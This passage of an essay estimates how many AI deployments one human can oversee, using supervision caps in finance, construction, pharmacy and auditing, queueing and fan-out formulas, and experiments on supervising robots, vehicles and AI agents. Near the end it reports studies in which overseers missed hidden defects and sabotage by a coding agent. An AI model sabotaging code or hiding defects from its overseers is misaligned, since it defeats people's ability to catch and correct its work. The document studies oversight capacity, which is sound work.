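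The firm must record in its written procedures why it considers the arrangement reasonable. FINRA's *SEC Approves New Supervision Rules* (2014) adds that FINRA will scrutinise the decision. It also addresses an argument AI vendors are likely to make, that a good monitoring tool lets one person cover more. A principal may use automated tools to review transactions, but remains responsible for the review and for any defect in the criteria the tool uses to select transactions.

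The presumption appears to be unchanged, since FINRA's regulatory agenda of October 2026 lists no amendment to Rule 3110 among the changes of the previous twelve months. Related rules may soon change. According to FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026), its board approved proposals to permanently let firms inspect their offices remotely, and to let them inspect some small locations less often. In ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Make Remote Inspections Permanent* (2026), a critic, Michael Bixby, said that permanent remote inspection "creates a huge gap in supervision", especially for agents in small remote offices. ThinkAdvisor reported that the board had already filed the proposals with the SEC, but the October agenda shows FINRA still preparing them. A wider review of branch supervision continues into 2027. The proposals concern periodic inspections and leave the on-site principal in place,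 but if FINRA accepts remote inspections, it may find it harder to insist that the supervisor be on site.

### Pharmacists and auditors

Every retail pharmacy in Great Britain must have a responsible pharmacist, who is in charge of the safe supply of medicines while the pharmacy is open. Section 72A of the Medicines Act 1968 prohibits one person from holding this role at two pharmacies at the same time, unless regulations allow it. A pharmacist can be responsible for one shop in the morning and another in the afternoon. The pharmacy must keep a record of who was responsible and when.

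In India, section 141 of the Companies Act 2013 bars anyone from auditing more than twenty companies at once. In an audit firm the limit applies to each partner, so a firm with ten partners can audit 200. Dormant companies, small companies and private companies with less than a billion rupees of paid-up capital don't count toward the limit. These exemptions allow for workload only crudely, because all other audits count equally, however much work they take.

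India's institute of chartered accountants limits each member to 60 tax audits a year. For a long time a firm could pool its partners' allowances and let one partner sign all the reports, up to 300 a year in a firm with five partners. In 2025 the institute announced that it would end this practice from April 2026.

### How people get round the limits

A cap on how many jobs one person may answer for does not ensure that the person does any of them. In August 2019 a platform with badly secured joists broke under nearly a ton of materials at a Bronx building site, and falling blocks killed one worker and seriously injured several others. The Bronx District Attorney (2023) charged three contractors over the death. According to Construction Dive, one of them was the site's superintendent, who had allegedly accepted $3,000 for the use of his credentials and never visited the site.

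These are allegations, but today's permit system would not catch the scheme they describe if the superintendent lent his name to only one site at a time. A lower cap could even make such schemes more attractive by making qualified names scarcer. The city's daily visit requirement didn't help either, because apparently nobody checked whether the visits took place.

Stand-ins are another weak point. Landlord v. Tenant's *Construction Super Fined for Leaving Site Unsupervised* describes a case in which unsafe excavation caused part of a building's foundation wall to break off, and the city ordered everyone out. The superintendent, who was on holiday, said he had left a competent person in charge. That person could not find the site log, and the judge ruled against the superintendent.

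New York can check attendance because superintendents must log their arrival and departure times at each site as they come and go. An inspector could compare the logs from two sites to see whether one person claimed to be at both at the same time. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Enforcement Action Bulletin* (2024) records $40,000 in penalties that January against four people who had failed to carry out a superintendent's duties.

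It is harder to say how often firms abuse FINRA's presumption. A firm does not need permission before it gives one principal two offices, so a stock paragraph in its procedures about an "experienced and capable" supervisor could go unchallenged until an examiner reads it. But the examiner can then check specific claims, such as that the principal is in each office twice a week, against travel records and staff accounts.

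| Design | What it prevents | How people evade it | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap (New York, US laboratories, India) | One name on a very long list | Renting a name; pooling allowances; counting several units as one | New York cited deaths and injuries in general; the laboratory rule gives no reason for five |
| Presumption with written reasons (FINRA) | A list that grows without anyone asking whether the person can cope | Stock reasons that nobody tests | The supervisor must regularly be present in each office |
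| Visit requirement (US laboratories; New York's daily visits) | An owner who never looks | Token visits, false records, weak stand-ins | No set number; the limit depends on how often the person must visit and for how long |

None of the three directly tests whether the person is competent. New York requires safety training for work on many sites, but El Diario NY reports that Brooklyn prosecutors have charged a training company with selling safety cards for $500 each to people who never took the course. The city is cancelling about 2,000 of the company's cards.

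### Which design would suit AI deployments

The best-supported limit in these rules is one, and it is based on physical presence, since a pharmacist cannot be in two shops at once. That reasoning does not apply to most AI deployments, because the chief operating officer can look at 40 dashboards from her desk. It may still apply where a person has to be ready to step in at any moment, for example while a new agent makes its first live payments. The pharmacist rule is a good model for that situation because it limits each person to one shop at a time and records each handover.

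A fixed cap on how many deployments one person can own would be easy to enforce. A firm could copy New York's permit system and have its launch software reject any deployment whose owner is already at the limit. But the cap would treat high-risk and low-risk deployments alike, and a firm could stay under it by counting platforms instead of deployments. New York has a similar counting problem with contiguous lots, so it requires the department's approval before one superintendent can cover several jobs there. An AI register likewise needs someone other than the owner to decide when two deployments can count as one.

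A presumption with written reasons seems the best fit for most deployments, because it allows for differences in workload without letting an owner's list of deployments grow unnoticed. FINRA's factors also need little change. Experience, training, capacity and time apply directly, and the rule separately requires that the principal has authority. Instead of asking whether the principal also sells, a firm would ask whether the owner has a bonus or target that depends on the system staying live. In place of distance, it would check whether she can see the logs and reach the controls herself during the hours the system runs. In place of the nature of each office, it would consider the volume, complexity and incident history of each deployment.

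Suppose the firm sets ten deployments as the normal number for one owner. To leave all 40 with the chief operating officer, it might write that 30 of them are internal search and drafting tools that together need her attention twice a month, and that a trained deputy runs each of the other ten. An auditor could check both statements against the records. If the firm wrote only that she is the senior executive for operations, that would explain why she is the named owner but not how she can oversee 40 deployments.

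FINRA is considering a similar approach. A principal must currently approve most communications with retail customers in advance, which FINRA says is difficult with large volumes of AI-generated content. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based*, FINRA has proposed that firms write their own procedures to decide which communications need prior approval. A firm under commercial pressure may make those procedures too lenient. For AI deployments, someone independent of the owner should therefore review the reasons for exceeding the normal number, and review them again whenever the owner's list of deployments grows.

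The number ten in this example is arbitrary, and none of these laws provides a better one. Some other limits reflect workload more closely, such as the four-case limit in anaesthesia, the daily limit on slides in American laboratories, and the ratios for drones and remotely supervised vehicles. But those limits apply to people who are doing or directing the work as it happens.

The laboratory rule would be a useful addition, with a documented review in place of the visit. The owner would have to examine each deployment at set intervals, record what she looked at and what she changed, and leave a minimum gap between reviews so that she could not do them all at the end of the year. The time this takes would limit how many deployments she could oversee, even without a fixed cap. Two half-day reviews a year for each of 40 deployments would take 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If riskier systems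 required a full day per deployment each quarter, the total would be 1,280 hours, or 32 weeks, and she would have to give some of the deployments to other people.

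## Calculating a limit from the attention each deployment needs

Besides reviewing her 40 deployments, the chief operating officer has to approve changes, deal with complaints and respond when something goes wrong. A firm can estimate her oversight span by adding up all of this work and comparing it with the time she has:

1. List the standing duties for each deployment, meaning the work that comes round even if nothing goes wrong, and estimate the hours they take each week.
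2. Measure how many escalations reach her per hour and how many minutes each one takes.
3. Set a ceiling on utilisation, the share of her available time that this work may fill.
4. Assign deployments to her, starting with those that could do the most harm, until the work reaches the ceiling.

An overseer's workload depends on how often each deployment needs attention as well as on how many deployments there are, so a limit should be based on measurement rather than a round number. Many chemical plants use a round number for a similar job. Their guideline is that one control-room operator can handle about 200 control loops (automatic controllers that each hold something like a temperature steady), with an upper limit of around 280. Loops also differ in how often they need attention, and according to Chemical Processing's *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload*, a literature search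 found no study that justifies the figure.

### Standing duties

Most of the ongoing work is reviewing logs, approving changes, handling complaints and re-testing the system after its supplier updates the underlying model. For the applicant-ranking tool, the chief operating officer might spend an hour and a half a week reading a sample of rankings, 45 minutes on proposed changes, an hour on complaints from rejected applicants and 45 minutes on re-testing, for a total of four hours. Less frequent duties are averaged by week, so a re-test that takes six hours every eight weeks counts as 45 minutes a week.

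*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without any declared update, so old test results gradually become less reliable. The paper is about military systems, but an invoice agent that stores notes about suppliers has the same problem, so its owner should re-test it on a schedule as well as after updates.

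The firm should time a review thorough enough for her to explain the results to an auditor, rather than the review she does now. If she skims the ranking tool's logs for five minutes a week and the firm uses that figure, it will calculate that she has room for dozens more deployments.

### Minutes per escalation

The number of escalations depends on a deployment's volume, so the firm has to count them for the whole deployment. The customer-service agent with 500 copies is a single line in the register, but at five minutes each, its 1,000 cases a day take about 83 hours of work a day.

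The time per escalation is easy to underestimate, because a log may record only the moment when somebody clicked "approve". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, studied how one person can run several robots, and divide the person's effort into four parts:

- choosing which robot to help;
- understanding that robot's situation;
- planning what it should do next;
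- giving it the instruction.

They think the second part, which they call context acquisition, is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots are. It takes longer when the robots differ from one another, because the person also has to remember what each one can do. So ten agents doing different jobs will probably take more minutes per escalation than ten doing similar jobs.

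A firm can measure this part separately. Scholtz did so for semi-autonomous vehicles in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition*, with separate figures for the time people needed to understand the situation and the time they needed to intervene. For AI deployments, the firm could record when the person opens a case, first acts on it and closes it.

False alarms also take up attention, because someone has to read them to find out they are false. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard formula for the number of robots per operator because it leaves out false alarms. Software that ranks alerts by urgency can help, but only if the ranking is good. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so that in a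 windstorm the guard sees mostly waving trees.

### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

Researchers who study operators often assume that a person should be busy at most 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace this limit to a 1978 study in which Schmidt modeled air traffic control as a queue and found that average delays rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. They also cite later experiments that found a similar effect at 70% when people redirected cruise missiles or controlled several drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that performance is significantly worse above 70%.

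Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment. They asked 28 students to keep simulated aircraft apart by setting their speeds, while utilisation, the share of time a student was busy, varied from about 33% to 90%. Errors rose with utilisation in a roughly straight line. According to their fitted equation, the chance of an error was about 30% at 50% utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The ceiling is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb about delay than as a point where errors suddenly increase.

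These experiments tested people who had to respond within seconds or minutes, so they do not directly support applying the 70% ceiling to standing duties. The chief operating officer can move a log review from Tuesday to Thursday, so she could probably plan to fill more than 70% of her week without falling behind. Applying the ceiling anyway is a judgement that she needs the remaining 30% for incidents and for reviews that overrun.

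An average also doesn't show how the work is spread out. Lee and colleagues note that 70% utilisation over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a six-minute break, or two rounds of seven minutes of work and a three-minute break. Over a five-day week, it could mean three and a half days with no free time. If the firm expects her to deal with urgent problems, it should check her utilisation by the day or hour as well as by the week.

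### The span for the 40 deployments

Suppose the firm sorts its 40 deployments by how much harm they could do and estimates the standing hours for each group. The chief operating officer works a 35-hour week and for now has no other duties. At 70% utilisation, she has 24.5 hours a week for oversight.

| Possible harm | Deployments | Hours a week for each | Hours a week for all | How many fit into 24.5 hours |
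|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Medium | 12 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Low | 24 | 0.25 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | | 34 | 14 |

Overseeing all 40 deployments would take 34 hours of her 35-hour week, leaving one hour for anything unexpected. Under the 24.5-hour ceiling, the four high-harm deployments take 16 hours and eight of the medium-harm ones take another eight. The last half-hour is enough for two low-harm deployments, which brings her span to 14. The other 26 need 9.5 hours a week from somebody else.

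The number of deployments she can oversee depends heavily on the order in which the firm assigns them. If it started with the low-harm ones, she could take all 24 of them, all 12 medium-harm ones and one high-harm one, or 37 deployments in 22 hours. Her span would look much better, but three of the four high-harm deployments would have no owner. A firm should therefore report the hours behind a span along with the number of deployments.

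The inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes considerably with them. In each row below, one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Hours a week for all 40 | Deployments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 14 |
| The ceiling is 60% | 34 | 9 |
| The ceiling is 80% | 34 | 16 |
| Each high-harm deployment needs 3 hours | 30 | 18 |
| Each high-harm deployment needs 5 hours | 38 | 10 |
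| Each medium deployment needs 30 minutes | 28 | 26 |
| Each low-harm deployment needs 30 minutes | 40 | 13 |
| She has only 10 hours a week for oversight | 34 | 4 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a chief operating officer, who also has a company to run. Ten hours at 70% utilisation gives her seven, which is enough for one high-harm deployment and three medium ones. If the medium deployments need half an hour each instead of an hour, the span nearly doubles, so a firm that wants a large span has a reason to underestimate that time. An auditor could ask to see how the firm measured it.

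These figures also assume that other people answer the live escalations. If she answered them too, the firm would have to add them to her hours:

standing hours + (escalations per week × minutes per escalation ÷ 60) ≤ ceiling × available hours

If each of her 14 deployments produced one five-minute escalation every two hours, she would receive 245 in a 35-hour week. Handling them would take about 20 hours, on top of the 24.5 she already spends on standing duties. She would have to give up most of the deployments or leave the escalations to an overseer.

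### Fan-out: how many running systems one overseer can handle

How many systems one person can oversee depends on how often the systems need help. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run at once "fan-out". They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it right.

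Suppose an agent runs for 115 minutes and then needs five minutes of the overseer's attention, after which it can run for another 115. Each cycle lasts 120 minutes, and the agent takes up 5/120 of her time. She could therefore handle 120 ÷ 5 = 24 such agents if they never needed her at the same moment. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

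The "+ 1" is the agent she is helping now, while the other 23 run without her. Olsen and Goodrich derive the formula from the fraction of a person's time that each robot needs.

They suggest two ways to measure neglect time. One is to give the machine a typical task and time how long it takes for its performance to fall below an acceptable minimum. The other is to watch people use it and time how long passes after each instruction before they give another or performance falls below the minimum. A firm can get the gaps between instructions from its logs, but they depend partly on trust, since an overseer who distrusts an agent will intervene sooner. Too much trust is presumably a greater danger for an auditor, because the overseer will leave long gaps between interventions and the agent will seem to need very little supervision.

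A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, an invoice agent that processes half as many invoices an hour will escalate about half as often. By this calculation, the overseer can then handle about twice as many agents, but together they process no more invoices than before.

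#### The correction for waiting

The basic formula assumes that the overseer notices every problem immediately and that no two agents need her at once. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a machine spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time includes any time a machine queues while the operator deals with another one, and any time before she notices that it needs help. With a five-minute interaction time, an average wait of five minutes cuts the fan-out in the example from 24 to 12.5.

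Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in an experiment to measure how much waiting occurs. Under the heavier workload, including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

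Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% of it under the lighter workload and 72% under the heavier one. In some cases a drone circled because its operator had forgotten to give it the next command. The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other fields. But AI deployments may well have the same weakness. The applicant-ranking tool could rank people badly for weeks without producing an alert, and the escalation count would stay low. The overseer would find the problem only by reading a sample of rankings, so a low escalation rate is no reason to cut the hours for log review.

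The correction is probably too strict for the time a machine spends queuing, because the operator is busy with another machine and loses no time. She may be doing nothing useful while a problem goes unnoticed, but the formula treats both kinds of waiting the same. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Crandall (2009) warns that neglect time and interaction time alone are not enough to describe how people and machines work together. The formulas have had mixed results in experiments. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, largely because most studies did not separate watching from intervening.

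### How long escalations wait

Queueing theory provides a way to estimate the waits before a firm assigns the work. The simplest version treats the overseer as a single server, like a shop with one till, and makes several assumptions:

- escalations arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate;
- handling times vary at random around an average, so that most are short and a few are long;
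- one overseer takes them one at a time, in order of arrival, and does nothing else;
- every escalation waits until she reaches it;
- a deployment keeps producing escalations at the same rate while earlier ones wait.

Suppose again that each escalation takes five minutes on average, so that she can handle 12 an hour, and that each deployment produces one every two hours. The average wait before she starts on a case is then:

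average wait = handling time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free)

With 12 deployments she receives six escalations an hour, which keep her busy for 30 minutes and leave 30 minutes free. The average wait is 5 × 30/30 = 5 minutes. With 18 deployments she is busy for 45 minutes and free for 15, so the average wait is 5 × 45/15 = 15 minutes. With 22 she is busy for 55 minutes and free for five, so the average wait is 5 × 55/5 = 55 minutes.

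| Deployments | Utilisation | Average wait | Share that wait more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 16 | 67% | 10 minutes | 9% |
| 18 | 75% | 15 minutes | 17% |
| 22 | 92% | 55 minutes | 56% |
| 23 | 96% | 115 minutes | 75% |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Waits rise so steeply because the overseer can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new escalations. Suppose she can handle 12 escalations an hour, and six have piled up after a busy half-hour. With 12 deployments, six new ones arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by six an hour and clears in about an hour. With 18 deployments, it shrinks by three an hour and takes about two hours to clear. With 22, it shrinks by only one an hour and takes about six hours, so another busy half-hour is likely before she has finished. With 24, she has no time left over on average, and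 the backlog tends to grow.

For the same reason, the basic fan-out formula is misleading as a staffing figure. It gives 24 for these deployments, and at 24 the queue never settles at a stable length.

Small measurement errors have large effects when an overseer is near full utilisation. If escalations take six minutes instead of five, the average wait with 18 deployments rises from 15 minutes to 54. If they take ten minutes, an overseer with 12 deployments has no free time, although the original estimate gave her half an hour free in every hour. A firm that timed only the click on "approve" could easily underestimate by that much.

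Some of the assumptions make the waits look too long. If every escalation took exactly five minutes, the average waits would be half as long. A queue that starts each morning empty would also need more than one shift to reach the 55-minute average. Other assumptions make the waits look too short. An overseer who also has meetings and standing duties will respond more slowly, and one faulty update can make many deployments escalate together. Such simultaneous escalations need a separate staffing plan, because these averages describe ordinary days.

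#### Choosing a ceiling for live work

At 70% utilisation, the overseer in the example could handle 16 deployments, with an average wait of ten minutes. The corrected fan-out formula gives a lower limit. With 12 deployments, the average wait is five minutes and the formula gives a limit of 12.5, so 12 is within the limit. With 16 deployments, the ten-minute wait lowers the limit to 8.7, so 16 is too many.

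The right figure depends on what a deployment does while it waits. An invoice agent that holds a payment until somebody answers does little harm in ten minutes, so the 70% ceiling is reasonable. A chatbot that has begun to give customers wrong advice about refunds may continue until the overseer steps in. For a system like that, the firm could decide on the longest acceptable average wait and work backwards. If the average must be no more than two minutes, the overseer can be busy for at most about 29% of her time, which allows six deployments. The firm could also reduce the harm by making the chatbot stop or hand over to a human when it detects a problem, which might cost less than adding overseers.

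### Why longer autonomous runs do not raise the span in proportion

AI agents can work on their own for much longer than they could a year ago. If neglect time doubled and interaction time stayed at five minutes, the fan-out formula would give nearly twice as many deployments per overseer. Vendors may cite the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take people about 24 hours.

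Using those 24 hours as the neglect time in the formula would be a mistake. The figure measures how long a skilled human would need for a task, which an agent may finish much faster or slower. The figure is also based on a 50% success rate, whereas neglect time ends when performance falls below an acceptable level, and few firms would accept an agent that pays suppliers correctly only half the time.

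The acceptable task length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If failures were equally likely at every point in a task, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about eight hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, so these figures are rough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure, so a published horizon may also be uncertain.

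AI agents do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some kinds of software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is growing. Research tasks inside an AI company may be unlike a firm's own deployments, but the difference between benchmark and real results is a good reason for the firm to measure neglect time on its own work. Both benchmark and real results are improving quickly, so the firm would need to repeat the measurement after each major update.

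Longer runs also leave more to review, because an agent usually makes more decisions in eight hours than in two. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Review time depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call software something of an exception, because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

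Suppose that an overseer needs five minutes to understand what an agent has been doing, and then one minute to review every ten minutes of its work. Interaction time now grows with the length of the run:

| Length of run | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 17 minutes | 8.1 |
| 4 hours | 29 minutes | 9.3 |
| 8 hours | 53 minutes | 10.1 |
| 24 hours | 149 minutes | 10.7 |

Making each run four times as long raises the fan-out only from about eight to ten. The fan-out stays below 11 however long the runs become, because review alone takes a tenth of the running time. To oversee many more deployments, the overseer would have to review a smaller share of the work or check it faster. Reviewing only a sample may be adequate for internal search tools, but it would be hard to justify for high-harm decisions unless the firm knew how many errors the sample was likely to miss.

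Longer runs also do little to reduce the standing duties. Rejected applicants complain about the ranking tool however long it has run without help, and every model update requires a re-test. Even if all 40 of the firm's agents could run twice as long on their own, standing duties would still limit the chief operating officer to overseeing about 14 of them.

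## Checking the limit against experiments on supervising several machines or AI agents

The calculated limits were 14 deployments for the chief operating officer and 12 to 16, depending on the method, for an overseer who answers live escalations. Researchers have tested limits like the overseer's by giving people different numbers of simulated robots, missiles, cars or ships to supervise and recording when their performance falls. The results have little bearing on the chief operating officer's limit, because nobody in these experiments had to read complaints, re-test a system or explain it to an auditor.

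### Robots and missiles

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) measured routine output and serious failures separately. Twelve people, ten of them students, sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. Each eight-minute session used two, four, six or eight robots. When a robot reached an object, the person had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for checking a camera image, and then send the robot to an exit. At the end of the session, the maze blew up and destroyed any robot still inside.

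People collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but no more with eight. The gain was only about three objects, although the larger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze. People also lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so losses had already risen at the team size where output peaked.

The scoring counted a lost robot the same as one uncollected object, and by that measure the best team size was four to six robots. Crandall and Cummings point out that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If a lost robot had counted as much as 50 uncollected objects, four robots would probably have been better than six. Similarly, an overseer who clears the most invoices per hour with six agents may still have too many if the extra load makes her miss a payment to a fraudster.

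The time people spent on each robot differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams, but they became worse at choosing which robot to help next. A firm that measured only how long each escalation took would miss this. It would also need to check whether the overseer dealt with the most urgent cases first.

People have coped with larger numbers when the machines were highly autonomous. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised eight, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when handling 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

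### Cars and ships

Remote supervision of vehicles is closer to the work of an AI overseer, because the machines mostly run themselves. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched three, five, seven and nine simulated self-driving cars in four 15-minute trials. They had to spot stuck cars and assign them to a separate operator, but did no driving and solved no problems themselves.

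According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the main paper on this experiment, people were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help when a car did not need it. This suggests that overseers can also perform worse when they have very few systems, although a firm could fill their spare time with other work.

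According to the paper's summary, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without their performance degrading significantly, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The two may refer to different measures, or the drop may have varied too much between people to be statistically significant. Either way, nine would be a poor number to plan on for a whole shift. The university is helping to develop remotely supervised vehicles in Solihull, so it has some interest in showing that one person can watch several.

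People relied heavily on the cars' own reports. Bogg and Birrell found that people sent help 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people handle alerts than of how well they catch failures that produce no alert.

After a car had stood still for ten seconds, its video frame normally turned amber to signal that the stop was probably temporary. When the researchers left this signal out, people intervened more often, both when the car seemed to need help and when it did not. The amber frame apparently reassured them in both cases. A dashboard that marks an AI agent as "probably fine" could likewise discourage an overseer from making necessary checks as well as pointless ones.

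The evidence for ships covers smaller numbers. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, asked 32 gamers and navigators to supervise one or three simulated ships. Each person first took over when the automation detected a critical event, and later had to detect one without its help. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. Performance was lower with three ships than with one, and lower when people had less time or no decision-support software. The experiment did not include two ships, so it cannot show whether the decline begins with the second ship or the third.

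Gamers and navigators did about equally well, so professional experience gave no clear advantage in these short scenarios. A person supervising several ships can also mistakenly attribute information about one ship to another, which Man and Persson call a "carryover effect". An overseer with several similar invoice agents could make the same mistake. For example, she might think she had checked a new supplier for one subsidiary when she had checked it for another.

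| Machines | People | Numbers compared | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in a maze | 12 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Output stopped rising at 6; losses were higher at 6 and 8 than at 2 and 4 |
| Missiles | 42 | 8, 12, 16 | 16 |
| Self-driving cars | 24 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Best at 5 to 7; people intervened too often at 3; accounts of 9 conflict |
| Ships | 32 | 1, 3 | 3 |

### Comparing the experiments with the calculations

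The counts in the table cannot simply replace the calculated limit of 12 to 16, because the machines needed attention at very different rates. In the car experiment, each car produced a situation that might call for help about once every ten minutes, so five cars produced about 30 an hour. The overseer's 12 deployments together produced only six escalations an hour.

The car supervisors also took only 13 seconds on average to respond to each situation, according to Coventry University, so 30 responses filled six or seven minutes of each hour. They spent most of the remaining time watching the screens. The utilisation formula counts only the time spent on escalations, so by that measure they could have managed far more cars, but they monitored best with five to seven.

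The limit of five to seven is therefore most relevant to deployments that need continuous watching, such as a new agent making its first live payments. The queue calculation is a better guide for deployments that reliably stop and ask for help. Many deployments fall in between, and their overseers need time both to watch and to answer requests for help.

Crandall and Cummings also tested the fan-out formula by using measurements from each team size to predict how many robots a person could run. The basic formula gave higher predictions when the measurements came from larger teams. People with few robots had time to interfere, which shortened the measured neglect time. With more robots, they left each one alone for longer, partly because it had further to travel. A firm will therefore probably underestimate an overseer's limit if it measures neglect time while she has only two agents, and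 may overestimate her limit if it measures while she has 20. It would be better to measure neglect time with about as many agents as the firm plans to assign her.

The version of the formula that includes waiting time gave much more consistent predictions, but they were lower than the four to six robots that people managed best. This gives some support for starting with the corrected figure of about 12 deployments rather than the uncorrected 24, since an estimate that is too low is easier to fix. The earlier drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell could not settle this because everyone in it supervised four drones.

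### People running several AI agents

Researchers studying AI agents have generally let people choose how many to run, or given everybody the same number. The most detailed figures come from software developers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three sessions, and most ran two to four. The most they had ever run at once was generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

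The developers mainly started extra agents to fill the time spent waiting for the first one, but all 14 described extra work coordinating and monitoring them. Some could not remember what they had asked an agent to do, and others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, yet developers missed them most often. One developer said that a person's brain would be "fried quickly" with several different features in progress.

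Long and colleagues then tested a dashboard that showed which agents needed help, along with tools for planning and logging the work. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on one set of six coding tasks with the new tools and 20 minutes on another set without them. At their busiest, they used an average of 2.31 agents without the tools and 3.25 with them. On average, they completed 4.19 of the six tasks without the tools and 5.69 with them.

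However, they did not feel significantly more in control or think that their interventions redirected the agents more successfully. They still expected to be comfortable supervising four agents in future with the tools, and between two and three without them. Their greater comfort is weak evidence that they could oversee four agents well, especially because the experiment did not require them to review the code. The experiment mainly shows that better tools let people keep more agents busy.

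Microsoft researchers ran the study on Microsoft employees, who used Copilot, an assistant the company sells. Microsoft therefore has an interest in showing that people can run more agents with the right software, although the researchers did report that control did not improve.

A second group, again mostly from Microsoft, studied errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a system whose agents operate a web browser. In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task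 and ten of 12 at the aquarium task.

Six of the wrong aquarium answers occurred because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and they still didn't reach the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but decided to trust it. Because everyone ran three tasks, the study can't show whether they would have caught more errors with only one.

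The other two studies suggest that dividing attention was only part of the problem. In the second, people reviewed finished tasks one at a time and judged whether the answer was right. They recognised 39% to 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In the third, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who had used the old display.

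The second study used GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, so its agents probably made more mistakes than a firm's agents would now. Fewer mistakes may not make the overseer's job easier, because the remaining ones may be less obvious, and after 50 correct answers she may check the next one less carefully.

People can also miss problems while appearing to check thoroughly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they detected varied widely. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

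To decide how many agents one person can oversee, a firm therefore needs to know how many serious errors overseers catch. It cannot rely on how many agents they feel able to handle or how many checks they perform. Few studies of AI agents have measured the number of serious errors caught, and none of those described here measured it at several different numbers of agents.

### How much an agent gives its overseer to read

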